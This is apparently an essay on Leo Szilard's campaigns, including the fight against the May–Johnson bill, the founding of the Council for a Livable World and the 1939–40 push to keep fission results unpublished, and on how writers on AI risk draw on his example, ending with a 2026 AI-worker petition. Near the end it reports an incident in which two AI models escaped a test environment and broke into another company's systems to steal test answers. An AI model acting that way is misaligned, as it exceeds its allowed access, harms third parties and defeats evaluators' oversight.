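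Szilard was certainly one of the leaders of the fight against May–Johnson, along with Condon and Urey. A biographical note in his own book of stories says that he "led the successful fight", but Condon's place inside the Senate committee probably mattered more to the new bill than anything Szilard said to the House. The scientists' first achievement was to delay the original bill. May had wanted a quick vote, and their protests gave the Senate and the President several weeks to change their minds. They managed this even though Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence all thought the bill acceptable.

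Secrecy had severely hampered Szilard's petition in July, but by October he could speak openly to hundreds of legislators, and the public was interested. Still, the victory was incomplete. Szilard's biographer Lanouette (2009) points out in *Scientists and Politicians* that the act also set up a Military Liaison Committee, which came to dominate weapons policy.

### "Are We on the Road to War?"

Szilard suggested a permanent peace lobby in 1952, reasoning that industrialists and unions already had lobbies of their own. His sense of electoral politics was poor. He privately proposed that Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson, the leaders of the opposing parties, run together in 1956. In April 1960 he advised John Kennedy to give $10,000 to Hubert Humphrey, Kennedy's rival for the Democratic nomination, whose campaign had run out of money, and Kennedy replied politely.

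In 1961 Szilard moved to Washington to see whether there was "a market for wisdom" there, and decided there was not. Senators would analyse the arms race lucidly in private, then add that they could not say the same in public. That October he told the trustees of Brandeis University that the country was in serious trouble. When they asked what they could do about it, he had no answer.

He worked one out within weeks and presented it at the Harvard Law School Forum on 17 November. In the printed version, *Are We on the Road to War?*, Szilard (1962) described the chances of getting through the next ten years without war as "slim". Bernstein reports that the Harvard forecast was for two years, but Szilard wrote ten in all his texts from Christmas 1961 onward. When the Cuban missile crisis came eleven months after the lecture, Szilard flew to Geneva in a panic. The war he expected did not come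 in that decade, which counts against his forecast but does not refute it, because he had allowed a slim chance of avoiding war.

Szilard saw no arms control agreement coming soon, so he proposed steps that America could take alone. He illustrated the difficulty with a story from Berlin. His friend Michael Polanyi had suggested that people should be one per cent more generous to others than others were to them. Szilard replied that everyone overrates his own generosity by 30 per cent, so people would have to aim for 31 per cent. He thought the two governments were even more biased.

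His programme first called for the President to order an end to "meaningless battles in the cold war". The United States had just used its votes at the International Atomic Energy Agency to install a Swedish director whom the Russians did not want. Szilard said it could have proposed a Russian instead, and that its victory had only made the agency less likely to find something useful to do.

He also wanted America to promise not to bomb Russian cities or bases unless somebody bombed American cities or bases, or bombed an ally's without provocation. On battlefield use, he kept to his 1958 pledge, which allowed atomic bombs only on invaded territory. The printed speech stops short of a no-first-use policy, although Bernstein describes Szilard's position as one. Szilard preferred the narrower promise because it would be easier to keep and therefore easier to believe.

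The most immediate political fight Szilard proposed was over plans to destroy Russia's missile and bomber bases in a first strike. Some Defense Department officials preferred to threaten the bases because threatening Russian cities meant threatening "murder and suicide", which nobody would believe in a quarrel over Berlin. Szilard answered that threatening the bases might make Russia more cautious for a year or two, but would lead to an all-out arms race. He thought opponents could win this argument because the administration itself had doubts. He dismissed bomb tests and fallout shelters, which worried many of his allies, as symptoms.

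### The experiment

Szilard told his audiences that he was running an experiment to find out whether a movement could succeed, not launching one. He asked listeners whether they would give 2 per cent of their income each year to political campaigns if they agreed with the objectives. He also asked them to show the speech to people at home and write to him with the names of those who could be counted on.

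By 12 February 1962, Szilard had spoken at nine universities and colleges, and he reported the results in a memorandum that month (Szilard, 1962). At Western Reserve, in Cleveland, he drew a mixed audience of about 1,800, but the students' response was "rather mediocre". At the University of Oregon, where he had expected little, 1,200 people came at three in the afternoon and 200 students returned the next day. Michael Brower, a Harvard graduate student, had distributed 11,300 copies of the speech, and another 2,500 had been distributed from Chicago. Ruth Adams, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, went through the mail and estimated that it contained about 400 firm pledges.

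That was at best one pledge for every 35 copies, and other campuses had printed their own copies. Szilard expected to reach 1,000 or 2,000 pledges if he carried on as he was, but he wanted 25,000 before he set up a lobby. He guessed that finding them would cost $2 a pledge, or $50,000 in all, and planned to raise some of it at $300-a-plate dinners. He compared one difficulty to the problem of the hen and the egg, because he had to say who would run the organisation to raise money, but could not ask anyone to help run it without saying who else had agreed.

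Szilard adjusted the plan as he travelled. At Christmas he had imagined that his minority might deliver ten per cent of the vote. By 9 January, in the text he used at Berkeley, he had lowered this to "a few per cent" and gave campaign money a larger part in the argument. In January he thought raising $20 million a year would take 200,000 members. In April he reduced the number to 150,000, which works out at $133 a year each, or 2 per cent of an income of about $6,700.

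### How the Council was to work

About fifteen distinguished scientists, called fellows, would elect a board of directors, which could include people from outside science. Szilard compared the fellows to the shareholders of a company. The board would take advice from people who knew Washington, hold hearings about every four months, and publish a list of immediate political objectives. Anyone who received these publications and actively supported at least one objective would count as a member of the movement.

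The lobby would then assign members to the congressional races that mattered, some to one race and some to another. Each member would write a cheque to the candidate but post it to the lobby's Washington office, which would forward it. The candidate would receive many small gifts and know where they had come from. To cover the lobby's costs, members whose surnames began with a particular letter would send it their 2 per cent for that year.

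Szilard did not think money could buy good policy. He believed a regular donor could expect a member of Congress to listen to him "as long as he talks sense", but a donor who talked nonsense would achieve nothing lasting, however much he gave. He proposed finding better candidates to replace members who could not understand the issue at all. The Council for a Livable World's *Founding* quotes him as saying that neither reason nor campaign contributions could do the job alone, but the combination "might very well do the job."

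The board first met on 2 June 1962, with Szilard and the chemist William Doering as co-chairmen. The organisation began as the Council for Abolishing War and later took the other name Szilard had suggested, the Council for a Livable World.

### South Dakota

The Council's first candidate was George McGovern, who was running for the Senate in South Dakota. As Lanouette explains, every senator has a vote on arms control treaties, but candidates in sparsely populated states need less money to win. If a campaign cost $200,000 in South Dakota and $2 million in New York, a $20,000 gift would pay for a tenth of the first but a hundredth of the second. Only the Senate votes on treaties, and approval requires a two-thirds majority, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one.

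McGovern won by 597 votes, so the Council's help may well have made the difference. But in a race that close, help from almost any other donor or volunteer may have been decisive too.

According to Bernstein, the Council also helped elect Frank Church of Idaho and Wayne Morse of Oregon in the next few years. He also lists Joseph Clark of Pennsylvania and Jacob Javits of New York, so the Council did not limit its support to states where campaigns were inexpensive.

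### Objections

Bernstein finds an elitist belief in scientists throughout Szilard's politics. In the title story of *The Voice of the Dolphins*, his 1961 book of satires, Szilard asked whether a democracy that considers one moron as good as one genius must also consider two morons better than one genius. Bernstein adds that Szilard distrusted participatory democracy and was offended by the civil rights sit-ins in the South.

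In practice, members had some protection against the scientists because they chose which objectives to support and wrote their own cheques, but they could not vote for the board. Szilard compared the arrangement to a company in which only scientists held shares. He also expected members to vote in federal elections solely on war and peace. In 1962 this meant setting aside civil rights, which was a lot to ask, particularly of people whose own rights were at stake.

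Other people stayed away because they were afraid of being associated with the Council. One Navy official called it "subversive and Communist inspired". A Harvard biologist who would soon win a Nobel Prize avoided taking part, telling a friend that it might ruin his chances of becoming a president's science adviser. Bernstein says that most scientists had similar fears. In February 1962, Szilard nevertheless listed about two dozen colleagues, several of them Nobel laureates, who had given him reason to think they sympathised. The Council was moderate by the standards of the later 1960s, working through elections and the two established parties.

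The objection that nobody can show what the donations achieved is harder to answer. Lanouette counted 118 senators and 199 representatives whom the Council had helped elect by 2009, and the Council for a Livable World (2022) put the total at 400. These figures leave out the candidates who lost, and many of the winners would have won anyway. The winners' votes also do not prove that the Council persuaded them, because it now has candidates fill in a questionnaire on nuclear weapons and defence spending before it endorses them, and so mostly supports people who already agree with it. Its best claim to have changed policy therefore rests on close races in which the other candidate would have voted differently.

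### The Council since Szilard

The Council's campaigns have mostly concerned treaties. In *It's our birthday! 30 facts you might not know about the Council* (2020), the Council says it helped win approval of the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, by giving members of Congress information and resources. It also claims a key role in the 1992 moratorium on American nuclear tests and in support for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. These are its own claims, and presidents, negotiators and other lobbies worked for the same measures. The Council could not save the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed two-thirds in favour.

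Much of what the Council helped to win has since been lost. The United States withdrew from the Iran agreement and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Council is still active and published an analysis of the coming midterm elections on 20 October 2026. A sister organisation, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, does research and public education, much like the separate research body Szilard had wanted alongside the lobby.

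The Council never became the "most powerful lobby that ever hit Washington" Szilard had described. In 2008 more than 40,000 members gave $1.1 million, or about $27 each, and in 2018 it raised nearly $1.2 million for candidates. In 1962, when a dollar bought far more, Szilard had hoped for $20 million a year.

### Two assessments of his organising

Lanouette concludes that scientists are often most effective when they create institutions that affect policy indirectly, and less effective when they try to make policy themselves. The Council and the *Bulletin*, which Szilard helped found, are good evidence for this. Both have lasted for decades, while his petition was filed away. But in 1961 the Ford Foundation refused his request to fund a National Society of Fellows to educate senior officials. Looking only at the organisations that survived makes founding institutions seem more reliable than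 it was. His direct lobbying against the May–Johnson bill also produced a faster and clearer result than the Council ever has.

The physicist Zia Mian, who received the American Physical Society's Szilard award in 2019, used his award lecture to praise Szilard for acting without any guarantee of success. He quoted Szilard's remark that "it is not necessary to succeed in order to persevere." Mian cares less about which method works best. He wants physicists to follow Szilard in speaking out together against injustice, taking responsibility for what their research makes possible, pressing decision-makers and educating the public. He suggests that Szilard might today organise scientists to press Congress to rule out the first use of nuclear weapons.

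Mian also credits Szilard with great faith that citizens would rise to the challenge once they understood it. This fits his work in 1946, when he proposed an Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to Einstein and helped draft its appeal for a million dollars to inform the public. By 1961, however, he was telling students that most Americans could not see past their bias in favour of their own country, and he designed the Council for the minority who could.

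## How writers on AI use Szilard's example

People who worry about advanced AI have gone back to Szilard because he seems to have done what they hope to do, which is to foresee a dangerous technology years ahead and try to make it less dangerous. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a 72-page report in which Katja Grace checked whether this story is true. The answer depends mostly on what Szilard did between 1934 and 1940.

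### Foresight and secrecy

Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, because British law let inventors give weapons patents to the Crown and have them kept secret. He warned the government of a small but real chance of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, from April 2014, Wellerstein, a historian, explains why he is not too impressed. Szilard had patented a conditional claim, that if one neutron could set off a nuclear event that released more than one, a chain reaction would follow. He knew of no such event, and some of the reactions he imagined would have released no energy at all. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have believed him.

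Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted the patent in order to show the idea to military experts, who might then pay for research. Grace leaves his purpose open. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises her findings, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. That failure may have been lucky. Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* reports that Szilard was later glad he had not got further in Britain, because Germany might then have built the bomb first.

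In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Weart pieced together Szilard's other effort, a campaign to stop physicists publishing. In 1935 Szilard proposed to the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann (later Lord Cherwell) that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patents for money.

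The discovery of fission gave Szilard a real candidate for a chain reaction. In January 1939 he asked Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia, to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming that the chain reaction would happen. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing, and said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

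A chain reaction can sustain itself only if each fission releases enough neutrons, and nobody had yet published how many it released. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Fermi gave in to Szilard and Edward Teller and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. At the end of the month Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that they still got credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

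The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists backed it, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could build the bomb or keep the secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, was the idea of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release had also misled the French into thinking that the main result was already out. Szilard corrected the mistake by cable, but Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now". On 22 April *Nature* printed his estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, though the true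 figure is about 2.5.

Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office about the article, and within a week German officials held a secret meeting on fission. In Britain, the article prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn his government.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and Herbert Anderson then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. In June Gregory Breit, whom Szilard and Eugene Wigner had won over, began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to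 a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks, without any government involvement, the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

Weart thinks the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) gives a reason for doubt in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed it, though they might have paid more attention to Fermi.

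Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things could have gone, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* reports that the Germans knew they could not separate the isotopes for a bomb in under five years, and that their weapons programme ended in July 1942. Judging Szilard by expected effect is fair, since he could not have known any of this in 1940, but it makes the claim that he slowed the project almost impossible to check.

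Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution in these years. He considers the letter to Roosevelt much less important, because the committee it produced only financed experiments, and the push to build a bomb came from a British report in 1941. Grace agrees that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. This fits Ord's figures, in which the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

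However, Wellerstein describes how the physicists' self-censorship turned by stages into Army secrecy. The Army's planners expected this secrecy to end soon after the war. It later limited who could sign Szilard's petition.

Ord's lessons suggest that AI research would be hard to keep secret for long. Hardly anyone thought of the chain reaction before fission was known, but afterwards Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. Secrecy can also alert others to the work being hidden. Soviet physicists realised in 1940 that America must be working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from the journals. One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb was possible, and Hiroshima revealed that to everyone.

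### Expertise without power

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis reached a bleaker conclusion about the same scientists in their report *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, which the AI researcher Lauro Langosco (2022) reviewed in *Linkpost*. They argue that Szilard and Bohr had prestige, relevant expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people, but were ignored anyway. They infer that only the person who makes a decision can reliably influence it.

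Lerangis explains the failures more fully in Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021). Officials thought a physicist's expertise was relevant only to technical problems. Large organisations also protect their official channels, because they cannot function if anyone with a good idea can bypass those channels. Szilard had no organisation behind him and nothing to bargain with.

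Szilard and Bohr met resistance when they took their ideas to political leaders. Byrnes and Szilard both recalled that their meeting in Spartanburg went badly. Byrnes wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression". In 1944 Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Russians about the bomb. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but the next month he made a secret agreement with Churchill to put Bohr under surveillance. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes". When Szilard offered in 1963 to take a plan for Berlin to Khrushchev, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, doubted that it would be useful "to conduct our relations with President Khrushchev through you".

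But the conclusion does not follow. The premises show that prestige, access, expertise and argument were not enough, but something else might have been. Lerangis contrasts Szilard with Vannevar Bush, who won over Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins and then got the President's approval for a new research agency in less than ten minutes. Bush was not the decision-maker, but he knew how Washington worked, had people ready to staff the agency, and was offering something the President wanted.

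Even Bush could not get international control of the bomb, though Wellerstein says he lobbied Stimson very hard for it and warned Truman in September 1945 of "a secret arms race". The arms race came anyway, so the scientists' failure must be partly due to what they were asking for. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examine whether international control was viable at all after the war. If it was not, better-connected scientists would have failed too.

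Szilard's successes are a further difficulty for Burja and Lerangis. In the spring of 1940, when the government had not paid the money it had promised for his experiments with Fermi, he did have something to bargain with. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he drafted a letter for Einstein warning the White House that Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction could work unless the funds arrived. This was apparently the paper he was withholding, and the money soon came. He had no vote on the May–Johnson bill, but he and his allies still helped to stop it. The secrecy campaign fits Burja and Lerangis's argument better, since the physicists controlled their own papers and so were the decision-makers.

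Burja and Lerangis can rightly answer that a few successes do not make influence reliable. But presidents do not reliably get their way either, and such a high standard is of little use in deciding what an adviser should do. Langosco is not fully convinced by their conclusion but accepts a weaker one, that people who want influence need a good model of the institutions they are dealing with. This fits the record better, though a good model is not enough. Szilard worked out how to reach Truman's White House in three days, but this only got him a meeting with Byrnes.

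Lerangis also interprets Szilard's whole career as a pursuit of the "Bund", a society of selected, almost monastic thinkers that Szilard imagined in the 1920s as a new ruling class. The Council for a Livable World somewhat resembles the Bund, since its scientist fellows chose its board. But the 1945 petition asked for no authority for scientists, so it doesn't fit this interpretation.

### The builder who warns

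Michael Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, uses Szilard as a precedent for AI engineers who raise alarms about their own work. In his August 2026 Forbes article, *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, he begins with the letter to Roosevelt, which he says "precipitated the launch of the Manhattan Project". Wellerstein and Grace give good reasons to think it did not. Posner also writes that the project's scientists had deep concerns "almost from the outset". Some may have, but Szilard was still urging Bush to go faster in January 1944.

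The letter is also an awkward precedent because Szilard was warning about a rival that turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, and his remedy was for America to pursue the same research. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Roberto Tallarita (2026) lists Szilard among the scientists who kept building despite the danger, partly because they feared the enemy would get there first. He hears similar arguments from AI developers today, and thinks it extremely likely that they will build superintelligent AI if it is feasible. Fear of the enemy fits Szilard's case until Germany's collapse. Another of Tallarita's reasons, that people could not believe the worst would really happen, fits him badly, because in 1939 he had insisted on assuming that it would.

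Other writers draw lessons from the Manhattan Project as a whole. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (4 December 2026) concludes from it that scientists have "considerable influence and agency", and therefore a heavy responsibility. This is nearly the opposite of what Burja and Lerangis conclude. Szilard's career partly supports both views, since scientists had a great deal of control over what they worked on and published before the Army arrived, but very little over what the government did with the bomb afterwards.

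### The petition of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some experts want an AI agreement modelled on nuclear arms control, but does not compare the statement with Szilard's petition. The comparison is worth making because both came from people who were building the technology and both asked the American government for some kind of restraint.

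The new petition was much larger, with 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026), compared with about 150 across all versions of the 1945 petition. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) lists signers from Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral as well as the companies in Nolan's headline. The signers were also more senior. Szilard was bypassing his superiors, whereas the 2026 signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text.

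The 2026 signers asked for less than Szilard did. He wanted the President to refrain from a specific action in the coming weeks. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. The headline of Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) overstates this request. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the text does not call for a stop or a pause. A request for tools requires nothing of the signers' employers yet, which may help explain why they endorsed it. The request is closer in substance to the Franck Report's proposal for international control than to Szilard's petition.

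Publicity was the greatest difference. Truman never saw Szilard's petition, and the public did not see it until at least 1958. The 2026 statement was news around the world within a day. It also followed an incident that OpenAI had disclosed, in which two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test.

The official response has been less impressive. Nolan reported no reply from the White House, which had been restricting individual models for the previous two months. The lead sponsors of three state AI laws answered on 4 September in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but they urged the companies to work together, whereas the employees had asked the government to act because they thought the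 companies could not.

Their reason was competition. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes them as saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same pressure. This is a problem for the advice to become the decision-maker, because Amodei already is one and still faces that pressure.

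Szilard's 1939 campaign is also a closer parallel to an AI slowdown than his petition is. A few laboratories had to withhold their results together, each feared that the others would publish first, and one refusal ended the plan. Szilard dealt with part of the problem by protecting everyone's claim to priority, but he gave Joliot no way to be sure that the others would comply. The AI companies want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown because they need the same assurance. Breit's committee succeeded a year later partly because nearly all important American physics papers passed through a few editors. The fall of France had also made the danger seem more urgent, and the committee never had to make a foreign laboratory comply.

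Campaign groups that favour AI safety also worked in the midterm elections of November 2026. Like the Council for a Livable World, they try to change who sits in Congress. The Council could concentrate on small states, where campaigns are cheaper, because only the Senate votes on treaties. An ordinary AI law needs a majority in both houses and usually the President's signature, so winning a few small-state Senate seats helps less. If the groups want an international treaty, Szilard's reasoning applies to them directly. In either case, like the Council, they will have trouble showing that their help decided a race.

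### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

Employees of AI companies work for private firms rather than a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project, so they have freedoms that Szilard lacked. They can publish a petition without risking prosecution under the Espionage Act, and they can move to a competitor. But a company that slows down has to worry about revenue, a pressure that General Groves did not face.

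The difference is also shrinking. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Lerangis warned technology founders in 2021 that "when you have a useful tool, politics will come to you".

The US government was the atomic bomb's only buyer, so if Szilard had persuaded Truman not to drop it on Japan, nobody else could have. AI companies sell to the whole world and have foreign rivals, so persuading one president would achieve much less. But campaigners on AI can also appeal to customers, state legislators and others, so if they fail to persuade one, they can try another.

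A weapon is also easier to renounce than a general technology. Szilard could ask the government not to use the bomb because its only purpose in 1945 was destruction. Nobody could sensibly ask the same about systems that people already use for ordinary work, so any restraint has to distinguish between kinds of development. Ord hoped in 2022 that the new technologies would avoid the arms-race dynamic, partly because they are not weapons. The pressure the signers describe suggests that commercial competition can produce a similar dynamic.

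Inspectors looking for a bomb programme would at least have had large things to find. By Ord's figures, about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge, mostly for plants to separate uranium, and at the end of the war America and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. The signers of 2026 are worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They want to manage the pace at which research is automated, but they say the tools for this do not yet exist. Szilard never had to plan for a bomb that could act on its own, and his plans for living with the bomb dealt with attacks, accidents and crews who fired without orders.
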